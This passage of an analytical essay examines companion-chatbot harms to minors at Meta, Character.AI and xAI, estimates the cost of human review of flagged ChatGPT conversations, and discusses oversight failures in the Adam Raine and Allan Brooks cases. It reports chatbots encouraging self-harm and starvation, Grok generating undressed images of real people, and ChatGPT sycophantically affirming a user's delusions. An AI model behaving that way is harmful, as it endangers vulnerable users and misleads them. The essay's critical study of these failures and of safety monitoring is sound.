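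The messages about parental controls look worst for Zuckerberg. In March 2024 two employees wrote that he had rejected the controls. One said that staff had pushed hard to let parents turn the chatbots off, but the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. Meanwhile, staff were working on romantic chatbots that users under 18 would be able to talk to.

New Mexico alleged that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected reasonable protections for children. Stone replied that the state was cherry-picking, and that even these documents showed Zuckerberg telling staff to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. Stone has a point about explicit content, but his reply doesn't address the employees' complaint about parental controls, which would have let families decide for themselves.

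The messages cited in the filing are other people's accounts of what Zuckerberg wanted, and none came from him. Managers who oppose a safety measure have good reason to say that the boss has already decided. The state's lawyers also chose which messages to publish, so the selection is biased in the same way as a leak. The objections are much more reliable evidence, because the people who made them wrote them down before anyone could know how the launch would go.

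Meta was also warned from outside the company. In September 2023 Senator Edward Markey asked it to keep minors away from its chatbots and asked whether it had studied their social and emotional effects on young people. In a second letter, he complained that Meta had ignored both the request and the question (Markey, 2025). He also quoted Meta's 2023 reply, in which a company vice president called it "imperative" to build models on data from teenagers as well as adults. Teenagers' conversations were therefore useful to Meta for building models as well as for showing them ads.

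The messages in the story include no usage target like OpenAI's 5% growth goal. Zuckerberg seemed to reveal his hopes on a podcast in spring 2025, when he said that people without a therapist would have an AI instead. An executive who expects chatbots to fill that role may sincerely believe that restrictions keep something useful from people, and his company would also gain a lot of usage if he were right.

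Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI characters only in January 2026, two years after Sinha's message and shortly before a jury was due to hear New Mexico's case. It said it would build a new version. Meta had earlier revised its written rules only when Reuters asked about them. The company may have had other reasons for acting when it did, but the arguments of the staff who objected in 2024 had not changed.

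### How Character.AI paid for long conversations

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (a different De Freitas from the one who studied farewells) founded Character.AI in 2021 after leaving Google. Their app offered a huge range of characters, most of them created by users. Role play has no natural end, unlike a request for a recipe, so the app was well suited to very long conversations.

Investors valued Character.AI at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). In 2024, Google licensed the company's technology and rehired both founders in a deal worth $2.7 billion.

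Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and its chief executive, Colin Adams, had to explain its finances under oath. Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) report his figures. All amounts below are monthly.

| | Earlier | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subscription revenue | $0.6 million (January 2024) | $2.8 million (August) |
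| Advertising revenue | $0.5 million (July 2025) | $2.5 million (August) |
| Computing costs | $13.8 million (2024) | $7.0 million (average, January–August) |

Even after the company halved its computing costs, it still spent more on computing each month than the $5.3 million it earned in its best month. Adams put the number of monthly users at about 12 million. By that count, each user brought in about 44 cents in August 2026, while computing cost about 58 cents per user in an average month that year.

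Adams also said that active users spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on the app. Until the company introduced ads in mid-2025, extra hours of chat brought in no revenue directly. But subscriptions covered a small fraction of the computing bill in 2024 and investors had to cover the rest, so the main thing the company could offer them was a large and devoted audience. This helps explain its early enthusiasm for long conversations.

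The ads changed this. They gave the company a direct reason to want more minutes from people who would never subscribe, and advertising revenue grew fivefold in 13 months. (In early 2026 it also began selling extras inside the app.)

Character.AI would probably have run out of money even if its product had been harmless. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company's announcement, attributes the bankruptcy to "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". But Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that by the company's own account the business was unsustainable even without its legal costs. The lawsuits made matters worse, partly by scaring off investors.

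### What Kentucky alleges

On January 8, 2026, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes it as the first such case brought by a state. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names the company and its two founders as defendants, but not Google. It accuses Character.AI of designing its products to entice children and of putting engagement ahead of their wellbeing. Many details were blacked out until Coleman filed an unredacted version in October.

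The new material in Kentucky's complaint includes conversations from 2025 in which one chatbot insulted a user who felt bad about their appearance and recommended starvation, and another encouraged a user's thoughts of self-harm (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). Kentucky says at least some of the users were children.

The most direct evidence of what Character.AI may have known is an email that a user sent to its help center in March 2025. The user reported that a chatbot had turned aggressive, mocked them as a mentally ill child and told them to jump off a bridge. If the email is genuine, a user told the company about this behavior seven months before it announced its strictest limits for teenagers. One email doesn't establish that a manager saw it, that staff ignored it or that the company had received many others like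 it. At OpenAI, by contrast, employees have described a discussion of the problem with the April 2025 update before its release.

Horwitz adds that it is unclear how people came to produce these chats. That matters because the app is built for fiction, and some users may have asked for a cruel character rather than come across one unexpectedly. This matters less if the user was a child or was plainly talking about their own body.

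Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters about the unredacted filing, but it has said that it prioritizes users' safety. When Kentucky first sued, the company said it would keep defending its technology and its "commitment to user safety" (WKMS, 2026). Google says it played no role in developing Character.AI's products. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that a journalist tried to reproduce the behavior in October 2026 and failed. That is mild evidence that the app had improved, but we can't infer much from a few attempts by one adult about what teenagers saw the year before.

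No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google settled the best-known earlier suit, in which Megan Garcia alleged that a chatbot had encouraged her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, to kill himself. Character.AI settled four other families' cases around the same time. These settlements did not determine whether the families' allegations were true. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury as of late October.

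### Removing teenagers from open-ended chat

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended conversations with its characters for users under 18 by November 25. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit teenagers to two hours a day, then lower the limit over the following weeks. The company also introduced a system for estimating users' ages. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child safety advocates praised the decision, though the age checks raised doubts.

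Character.AI gave up much more here than OpenAI ever has for teenagers, because open-ended conversation was its product. The company told TIME that the two youngest generations were the core of its more than 6 million daily users, who spent 70 to 80 minutes a day on the app. Karandeep Anand, who had become chief executive that year, accepted that some users would leave: "if it means some users churn, then some users churn".

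Anand said the timing had nothing to do with the lawsuits. He pointed to research, including work by OpenAI and Anthropic on sycophancy, suggesting that long-term use of chatbots could be unhealthy or was at least poorly understood. That may have been part of his reasoning, but the company had faced lawsuits from parents for a year. It announced the change a day after two senators said they would introduce a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors, and in the same month that California passed the first state law on such products. We can't separate his judgment from that pressure, and both were reasons to make the change, since a product that may soon be illegal for minors is also a bad investment.

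It is hard to say how much revenue the limits cost the company. Total monthly revenue peaked at $5.3 million in August 2026, nine months after the deadline, but the company was also expanding its advertising and marketing, and revenue might have risen further with teenagers still chatting.

The usage figures are even less useful. TIME reported 70 to 80 minutes in late 2025 and Adams's declaration gives an average of 120, but the two figures may use different definitions, and Rijo notes that the declaration doesn't date its average. If the 120-minute figure does describe the app without teenagers' chats, the remaining adults were very heavy users.

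A rough calculation suggests that restricting minors' use lost Character.AI little money and may even have saved it some. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, cites 2.1 million US accounts whose owners had declared that they were under 18. If all of them had been active, and each had earned and cost the company as much as the average user did in 2026, cutting them off completely would have lost about $0.9 million a month in revenue and saved about $1.2 million a month in computing. But many of the accounts were probably dormant, teenagers probably pay less than adults, and they could still use other parts of the app. Still, when the average user costs more than they bring in, losing users can save a company money.

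The limits reduced Character.AI's growth and gave investors less reason to fund it. Anand tried to replace the lost conversations with other activities for teenagers, including a feed of short AI-generated videos that TIME compared to TikTok's. Such a feed removes the risk that a character will encourage a child to self-harm, but the company still has an incentive to keep the child watching.

Anand also wanted the law to impose the same limits on his competitors. He told TIME it would be "really sad" if teenagers simply moved to platforms that took less responsibility, and he welcomed a bill to ban companion apps for everyone under 18. Applying the limits to competitors was also in his company's interest, like Meta's wish to have the same rules apply to TikTok and YouTube. He had reason to worry about rivals, since companion apps' mobile revenue was $150 million in the first quarter of 2026,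 more than 12 times the figure three years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). Anand expected to bring typed conversations back for teenagers eventually, once the technology was safer.

He did not stay to do so, and joined Disney as chief technology officer in September 2026, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for some of Character.AI's intellectual property and to help keep the service running during the bankruptcy. *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney ahead of bankruptcy* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Disney also hired 66 of the company's 86 employees, leaving 18 to run the app. That is one employee for roughly 670,000 monthly users, not counting contractors or the former staff who are helping from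 Disney. The company's ability to monitor conversations now depends on a very small group.

IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* (2026) reports that by the end of November, 42 attorneys general had asked the bankruptcy court to stop Character.AI from selling users' chat histories, including sensitive conversations with minors. When a company attracts intimate conversations, its records of them may outlast its promises about how it will treat them.

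### xAI's companions and image tool

xAI added companions to Grok in July 2025, first for paying subscribers. The best known was Ani, a flirtatious anime woman. Users who kept talking to her raised an affection score, and a high enough score unlocked more sexual behavior. Chai's methods for keeping people talking were invisible to its users, but with Ani the reward for continuing was part of the game.

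A month later, 44 attorneys general wrote to a dozen AI companies about chatbots' sexual conversations with children. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states in demanding companies end predatory AI* lists xAI, Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the recipients. The letter relied on Meta's internal documents and on reports about other chatbots, so receiving it is weak evidence about a company's own conduct.

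xAI's clearest test came around the start of 2026. Users of X, the social network that belongs to the same company, found that they could post a photograph of a woman and ask Grok to undress her or put her in a bikini, and Grok published the result for everyone to see. Some of the pictures were of children. On January 9 xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Governments kept objecting, several regulators opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. On January 14 X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers or anyone else. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made.

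The first restriction, requiring payment, probably deterred some abuse, because a subscriber is easier to identify. It also kept the tool available to the customers who brought in revenue, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-4o. xAI prohibited the edits altogether only five days later, far less time than Meta needed with its companions. The difference in speed probably had more to do with visibility than with attitude. Victims, journalists and regulators could all see the images, whereas a conversation with Ani or one of Meta's characters is normally private.

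These events show that xAI released sexual features with weak protections and made concessions under pressure, but not who inside the company objected, what usage its managers expected or whether anyone proposed stricter limits before launch. Unlike the Meta messages, they can't establish that managers overruled a specific warning.

### Business model or values?

Anthropic, by contrast, earns most of its money from businesses, requires people who use Claude directly to be adults, and has had no comparable scandal over romantic chatbots. Its customers help explain the difference. An employer who buys Claude to write software doesn't benefit if staff become romantically attached to it. Anthropic could therefore stay out of the companion market without giving up much revenue, and entering would have risked its reputation with business customers.

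Whether a company relies on ads or subscriptions seems to matter less. Meta sells advertising, xAI sold Grok mainly by subscription, and Character.AI relied on investors and subscribers before it added ads, yet all three offered romantic characters. All three sell to the person chatting, and each was trying to stand out against ChatGPT, which had far more users than Grok or Character.AI. Some people want a flirtatious companion enough to pay for one or return to it daily, which can bring in subscription or advertising revenue.

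But a business model can't explain why people at the same company disagreed. Sinha, Davis, Clegg and Zuckerberg all worked for a business that relied on advertising, yet they wanted different rules. Zuckerberg prevailed because he had the authority. He also controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so other investors could not have overruled him. At OpenAI, by contrast, investors' doubts came shortly before the company shelved its plan for adult content.

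It also can't explain why Character.AI became stricter as it became more dependent on ads. The company's advertising was growing quickly in the second half of 2025, which should have made teenagers' time more valuable to it, but it still stopped offering them open-ended chats. A new chief executive and the threat of lawsuits and legislation are better explanations.

A company with strong values is not always cautious. Zuckerberg reportedly defended looser rules by appealing to choice and non-censorship, much as Altman defended erotica. That principle is persuasive for adults but much less so for a fourteen-year-old, and it supports parental controls, which Zuckerberg reportedly rejected.

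Anthropic's early work offers some support for an explanation based on values. It had developed a test for sycophancy by 2022, before it sold a chatbot, so it can't have done so to please business customers. But running a test is a small sacrifice compared with giving up a popular product. The founders' values also probably influenced which customers they pursued, since people who dislike the idea of selling romantic chatbots are more likely to build a company that doesn't need to. That makes the two explanations hard to separate.

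Judging from a handful of cases, the business model, meaning who the customer is, probably explains more of the gap between Anthropic and the other companies, while the people in charge explain more of how each company behaved after warnings from staff or outsiders. Anthropic has never had to give up a large part of its income to protect lonely or underage users, so nobody knows whether it would. Character.AI did stop offering its core product to teenagers, but only after a year of lawsuits, and when it was losing money on the average user.

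## What it costs to have people review conversations

Character.AI's 18 remaining employees can read almost none of what its users write. OpenAI has about a hundred times as many users and far more money. If OpenAI wanted people to read every conversation in which someone seemed to be in danger, the cost would depend on how many conversations its software flagged, how long each took to read, and how much each hour of review cost.

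### A first estimate

The yearly cost of human review is

conversations flagged per week × (minutes each ÷ 60) × hourly cost × 52.

OpenAI came close to publishing the first number in October 2025, when *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week, according to *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

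The other two numbers, five minutes of review per person flagged and $30 per hour of review, are assumptions. The hourly figure covers pay, supervision, software and office space. At those rates, each case costs $2.50. Reviewing 1.2 million cases a week would take 100,000 hours, the work of 2,500 full-time staff, and cost $156 million a year. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026. At the same 0.15% rate, that would mean 1.8 million cases a week and a cost of $234 million a year.

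OpenAI warned that its estimates "may change materially" as its methods improve. The user count is also uncertain. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that it can count a person more than once if they have several accounts or devices. This has a limited effect on the cost of review, because somebody would have to read a worrying conversation whichever account it came from. Repeat cases probably matter more. A woman who has been suicidal for two months could appear in the weekly count eight times, and a reviewer with last week's notes might need only a minute to see that nothing had changed.

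The estimate also covers only suicide. Adding OpenAI's figures for possible psychosis or mania (0.07%) and for emotional attachment (also 0.15%) would raise the cost to at most $577 million, and probably less, because some people fall into more than one category.

### What false alarms add

This assumes that the company already knows which conversations to read. In practice a classifier has to find them, and it will miss some and flag others wrongly. If it catches 95% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, then with 800 million users it sends reviewers 1.14 million real cases and about 8 million false alarms each week. Reviewers would have to read the conversations of 9.1 million people, only one in eight of whom is a real case, and the cost would rise to $1.2 billion a year.

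OpenAI compares detecting suicidal planning to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Only about one user in 670 shows signs of such planning, so wrongly flagging even 1% of the others would produce many more false alarms than there are real cases.

The next table uses 1.2 billion weekly users and keeps the other assumptions.

| Other users wrongly flagged | Cases to read per week | Share that are real | Full-time reviewers | Cost per year |
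| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.7 million | 100% | 3,600 | $0.22 billion |
| 0.1% | 2.9 million | 59% | 6,100 | $0.38 billion |
| 1% | 13.7 million | 12% | 28,500 | $1.78 billion |
| 3% | 37.7 million | 5% | 78,500 | $4.90 billion |

Having people review 0.1% of conversations instead of 1% saves $1.4 billion a year. That is more than the company would save by moving the work somewhere labor costs $10 an hour instead of $30. A better classifier can therefore pay for itself quickly.

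The error rates in the table are invented for the example, and 1% is harder to achieve than it sounds because the rates apply to users, while classifiers label messages. In mid-2025, ChatGPT's users sent about 18 billion messages a week, or very roughly 25 each. To wrongly flag only 1% of users in a week, a classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless message in 2,500. If it wrongly flagged one in 100, and a reviewer spent five minutes on each, reviewing the false alarms alone would cost more than $23 billion a year.

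### Can OpenAI afford it?

Zitron (2026) published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. In 2025 the company had revenue of $13.07 billion. It paid Microsoft $17.2 billion, which is the nearest available figure for its computing costs, and spent $5.73 billion on sales and marketing. Review at $1.2 billion a year would have equaled 9% of its revenue, 7% of its payments to Microsoft, or about a fifth of its sales and marketing spending.

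The estimated cost of review has since fallen as a share of OpenAI's revenue. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company expects revenue of about $35 billion in 2026. The updated estimate of $1.78 billion is 5% of that, and the estimate that excludes false alarms is less than 1%. ChatGPT's weekly users have increased by half since October 2025, while annual revenue has nearly tripled, so OpenAI earns more per user and can pay to have more of each user's conversations read.

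On the other hand, OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter alone, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. Managers under that pressure will question any new expense of $1.78 billion. But this expense equals about twelve days of the company's recent losses, so it would not decide whether OpenAI survives.

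A more careful review, in which a mental health professional spent 15 minutes on each case at $60 an hour, would cost $15 per case instead of $2.50. The total would be $10.7 billion a year, or 30% of revenue. Most of that would pay for professionals to read false alarms. If cheaper reviewers or a second program could first remove all the false alarms, the professionals' work would cost about $1.3 billion a year. OpenAI can probably afford either a quick look at everything its software flags or a careful look at the serious cases, but it can't afford a careful look at everything flagged.

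Smaller companies have less money to spend on review. If all of Character.AI's 12 million monthly users came every week, and the same rates applied, it would need about 285 full-time reviewers, at a cost of $1.5 million a month. That is more than a quarter of what it earned in its best month. The cost could be higher, because a companion app may well attract a larger share of people in distress than ChatGPT does.

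### What reviewers earn and how many there are

The assumptions of $30 and five minutes are in a realistic range, though the evidence comes from related work. Perrigo's investigation for TIME, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic* (2023), described people in Kenya who labeled violent and sexual text to train a filter for OpenAI. OpenAI paid their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour for the work, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. They told TIME they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or two to four minutes each. Sama said the number was 70, or nearly eight minutes each.

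Newton (2019) reported in *The Trauma Floor*, an article in The Verge, that contractors reviewing Facebook posts in Phoenix, Arizona, earned $28,800 a year, or about $14 an hour for full-time work. The median Facebook employee earned $240,000. Someone who judges whether a stranger is about to die should probably have more training than either group, so $30 may be too low for a good service.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish how many people moderate content in the EU's official languages. In the first reports, in autumn 2023, YouTube listed 16,974, TikTok 6,125 and X 2,294. Many of these people probably also handle posts from outside the EU, because the languages include English and Spanish. The 28,500 reviewers in the table exceed the three platforms' combined total. Hiring that many would be a major effort for OpenAI, but social media companies have already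 built workforces of the same order of magnitude.

Those workforces may be too small. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated a system in which software ranks tweets by how hateful they seem and how much attention they get in their first ten minutes, and moderators start at the top of the list. Roughly 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent much of the exposure to German hate speech, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many. Platforms' reported staffing was insufficient. However, the study found that AI-guided review could prevent most engagement with hateful posts and cost less than the maximum fines regulators can impose.

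The maximum fine under the Digital Services Act is 6% of worldwide annual revenue. For OpenAI that would be about $2.1 billion, more than the estimated $1.78 billion cost of review. But this would give OpenAI a financial reason to pay for review only if it expected the act to cover private chats and regulators to impose nearly the maximum fine every year.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's replies to people in distress were acceptable, the clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. Judging a reply is different from judging how much danger someone is in, but a contractor with five minutes will surely get some of these cases wrong too. If reviewers dismissed one real case in ten, they would miss about 171,000 people a week.

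### Replacing reviewers with AI

A language model can read a conversation for a tiny fraction of $2.50. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared models with people at spotting videos that advertisers would not want their ads beside. It calculated the human cost as this section does, by multiplying review time by hourly pay, and found every model much cheaper. The smallest models were as accurate as larger ones and cheaper still. The study recommends hybrid systems, in which models do most of the work and people do the rest. The right division of labor may differ for chatbots, because misreading a daughter's message can harm a family far more than appearing beside the wrong video harms an advertiser.

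Suppose OpenAI put a second model between the classifier and the reviewers, and it dismissed 90% of the false alarms but also, by mistake, 5% of the real cases. Reviewers would then have 2.8 million cases to read each week instead of 13.7 million, and the yearly cost would fall from $1.78 billion to $367 million. The company would also miss another 85,500 people a week who showed signs of suicidal planning. Without the second model, reviewers could find those people at an extra cost of about $320 each. That seems cheap if a reviewer can make a phone call that might save someone's life, but expensive if the reviewer can only send the same hotline number that ChatGPT has already given.

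In August 2025 TikTok put several hundred UK moderation jobs at risk as it moved more of the work to AI. Staff in Berlin had gone on strike that summer over a similar plan affecting about 150 people. TikTok said automated systems already found and took down more than 85% of the posts it removed for breaking its rules. That figure leaves out harmful posts that nobody found, so it doesn't show how well the systems work. It would rise to 100% if TikTok dismissed every moderator and removed only what its software caught.

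Meta announced in March 2026 that it would shift more of its content enforcement to AI systems and rely less on outside contractors. It said that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer errors. That claim may well be right, since current models are far better at reading than the ones platforms used a few years ago. But Meta chose which results to publish, and solicitation tends to follow patterns that a program can learn, while signs of suicidal intent are often more personal and indirect.

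The closest thing to an independent test came in spring 2020, when the pandemic forced platforms to send reviewers home. YouTube relied more on software and removed over 11 million videos in three months, about twice the usual number. It reinstated roughly half of the videos whose owners appealed. Facebook, which depended heavily on people to review suicide and self-injury content, acted on 911,000 pieces of it that quarter, down from 1.7 million the quarter before, and attributed the drop to having fewer reviewers. The software of 2020 was primitive, so we can't use these figures to estimate how many mistakes a 2026 model would make. They do suggest that automation can remove too much or too little, depending on how a company sets it up.

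Better models may not remove every reason to keep people involved. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that a language model judges messages by past language and its context, while meaning depends on how people use words now. For example, teenagers write "unalive" to get around filters for "kill". A company can retrain its model to recognize a new expression, but someone has to notice it first, often a person reading conversations. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* also tested GPT-5.1, a leading model from late 2025, and found that full automation would either remove large amounts of harmless material or leave up a substantial share of the hate speech.

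### OpenAI's tool for abusive images

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new classifier for child sexual abuse images. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer of the images users upload than its existing tool did, while finding about as many abusive ones.

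If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 100 showed abuse, the new one would flag 520, of which about 100 would show abuse. The share of correct flags would rise from 10% to 19%, which matches OpenAI's statement that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse. The number of items in the cost formula would fall by 48%. The cost would probably fall by less than 48%, because reviewers have to report real abuse images, which likely makes them take longer to handle than false alarms.

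The estimate applies to images, and classifying a picture differs from judging whether a man who writes about a knife intends to use it. Results also varied among the companies that tried the tool early. At fal, which hosts AI image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.

OpenAI also published how often the tool misses abuse, which hardly anyone else in the field does. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) praises this and points out that the main signal caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups OpenAI reported. Human reviewers can't correct this because they see only flagged images. The researchers expect other companies' tools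 to have similar gaps, but those companies don't publish the figures.

The tool is free for approved organizations. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) says that an applicant must have a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. ROOST, a nonprofit, offers free software for that work, but organizations still need people to do the reviewing.

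OpenAI relies less on human judgment where the penalty is mild. When someone tries to find abusive material in ChatGPT, it now shows a warning, removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. A user flagged by mistake would lose a day's access, which is annoying but easy to fix. Repeated violations can lead to a permanent ban or a report to the authorities, and a mistake at that stage could do lasting damage.

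### Trauma and delay

Reviewing disturbing material can harm the people who do it. One of the Kenyan workers told TIME they had recurring visions after reading a graphic description of a man abusing an animal in front of a child. Sama ended its work for OpenAI eight months early. In Phoenix, Facebook's contractors got nine minutes of "wellness time" a day to recover from what they had seen. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators who said the work had given them post-traumatic stress and other conditions. The settlement covered 11,250 people, or about $4,600 each before legal fees. Somebody who develops a lasting disorder can easily lose more than that in wages, so workers bore much of the loss themselves.

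Rodriguez and colleagues note that classifiers can reduce how much traumatic material investigators have to look at. Whether this benefits each reviewer depends on staffing. In the example above, the new image tool removes 480 harmless pictures from the queue and leaves all 100 abusive ones. If the company then halves its review staff, each remaining reviewer sees about twice as many abusive images per shift. Limiting reviewers to four hours a day of such material would protect them better, but if the company paid them for the other four hours, each hour of review would cost roughly twice as much.

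Human review also takes time. A person can't check a reply before ChatGPT sends it, since even a second or two of waiting made Chai's users write less, so review happens after the user has read the answer. Suppose one reviewer handles every flag in Hungarian, each takes five minutes on average, and they arrive at random. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 20 minutes if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and 95 minutes at 95%. The company can only shorten the wait by paying somebody to be idle for part of the day. A large team sharing one queue has much shorter waits when its reviewers are equally busy, so the problem is worst for small companies and less common languages.

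### Privacy as a reason to read less

In the example with 1.2 billion users and a 1% rate of false alarms, strangers would read the conversations of 12 million people a week who had given no sign of planning suicide. If those errors fell on random users each week, about 40% of regular users would have a harmless conversation read within a year. In reality, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as crime writers, nurses and patients with long-term depression.

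Human review could do harm even if every reviewer were discreet. Some people tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else because they believe no person will read them. If they learn that a reviewer might, some will stop, and neither the chatbot nor a reviewer can respond to what they keep to themselves. How many would stop is hard to say.

Altman has argued that conversations with an AI deserve protection like those with a doctor or lawyer. The comparison supports strict limits on reading conversations, but not a complete ban, since doctors in many places may break confidentiality to prevent serious harm. It is also imperfect, because a doctor has already heard what the patient said, whereas at OpenAI a third person has to open the conversation to find out whether there is any danger. This is more intrusive, and it means the classifier's accuracy affects privacy as well as spending.

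OpenAI says it limits access to conversations. Its *Combating online child sexual exploitation* states that experts review possible child abuse only after a classifier has flagged it. *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) says that parents can't see their teenagers' conversations by default, but that the company may notify them if software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. OpenAI says it then shares only the information that parents or emergency responders need. Whether these rules are sensible is a separate question from how reviewers have applied them in real cases.

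Reviewing fewer conversations also saves money, so a company may cite privacy when its real concern is cost. One way to judge is to look at what else it does with the same conversations. OpenAI hires contractors to read real chats to improve ChatGPT, and Meta uses conversations with its chatbot to choose ads. OpenAI can fairly answer that its contractors don't see usernames, while a safety reviewer may need to identify the user. But if a company lets contractors read a conversation to grade the chatbot's replies, it is harder to accept that the conversation is too private for a safety check.

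Privacy and safety don't always conflict. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of users instead of 1% and still caught as many of those at risk, reviewers would read the conversations of nearly 11 million fewer people each week. A company can also hide the user's name until a reviewer decides to act, or show only the messages around the alarming one. But those messages may leave out context the reviewer needs. For example, a line about waiting in a parking lot with a knife may come from a short story that the user introduced forty messages earlier.

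## What happened to conversations that were flagged

Paying for reviewers helps only if flagged conversations reach them and they can act on what they read. Oversight can fail because software misses the danger, nobody is free to read what it flagged, company policy calls for no action, or the people who read the conversation make the wrong decision. Only a shortage of reviewers is plainly a matter of cost. The best-documented cases all involve ChatGPT, and in most of them OpenAI's staff or software had detected the problem.

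### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. According to his parents' lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. His parents allege that nobody at OpenAI intervened.

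If those figures are right, detection worked. One flagged message about self-harm is weak evidence that someone is in danger, but a run of them is much stronger evidence, and looking for runs would also reduce false alarms. If errors are random, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless users in a given week flags only about 0.005% of them twice. With 800 million users, that is 40,000 people instead of 8 million, though the real reduction would be smaller because the same people tend to be wrongly flagged more than once. A rule based on repeated flags could have identified Adam four months before he died.

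The main failure was in OpenAI's rules, which don't seem to have required human review of conversations flagged for self-harm. A New York Times investigation, reprinted in Khaleej Times, found that the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for self-harm or distress. When OpenAI described its human review in August 2025, on the day the Raines sued, it mentioned review only for users who were planning to harm others.

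OpenAI cited privacy as its reason for not calling the police about self-harm. Police visits can also end badly. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) recounts the death of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with serious mental illness who had developed delusions about ChatGPT. His father called the police, hoping they would take him for a psychiatric evaluation. Taylor reportedly charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot him dead. But companies have many other ways to respond. In the same August post, OpenAI said it was exploring messages to a contact chosen by the user and a network of therapists reachable through ChatGPT, neither of which was available to Adam.

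OpenAI disputes the family's account. Its *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the complaint quoted selective portions of the chats that need more context, and that OpenAI gave the transcripts to the court under seal. In its formal answer to the suit, the company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation for The Observer, reports that the company also argued he had broken its terms of service.

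The missing context may well affect whether a court holds ChatGPT responsible for his death, but it does much less to explain why the flags led to no action. If ChatGPT pointed him to help more than 100 times, the danger was visible in the conversation each time, which supports the parents' complaint that nobody acted on it.

### Allan Brooks

In the spring of 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that the fate of the world depended on. ChatGPT encouraged him for about three weeks and 300 hours, or roughly 14 hours a day. OpenAI could have noticed use this heavy from its usage data, without reading the conversations.

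Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later studied Brooks's whole conversation with ChatGPT. OpenAI and MIT had built and published classifiers for this kind of problem, and Adler ran some of them on a sample of 200 ChatGPT messages. More than 85% showed unwavering agreement with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was special. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the problem, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

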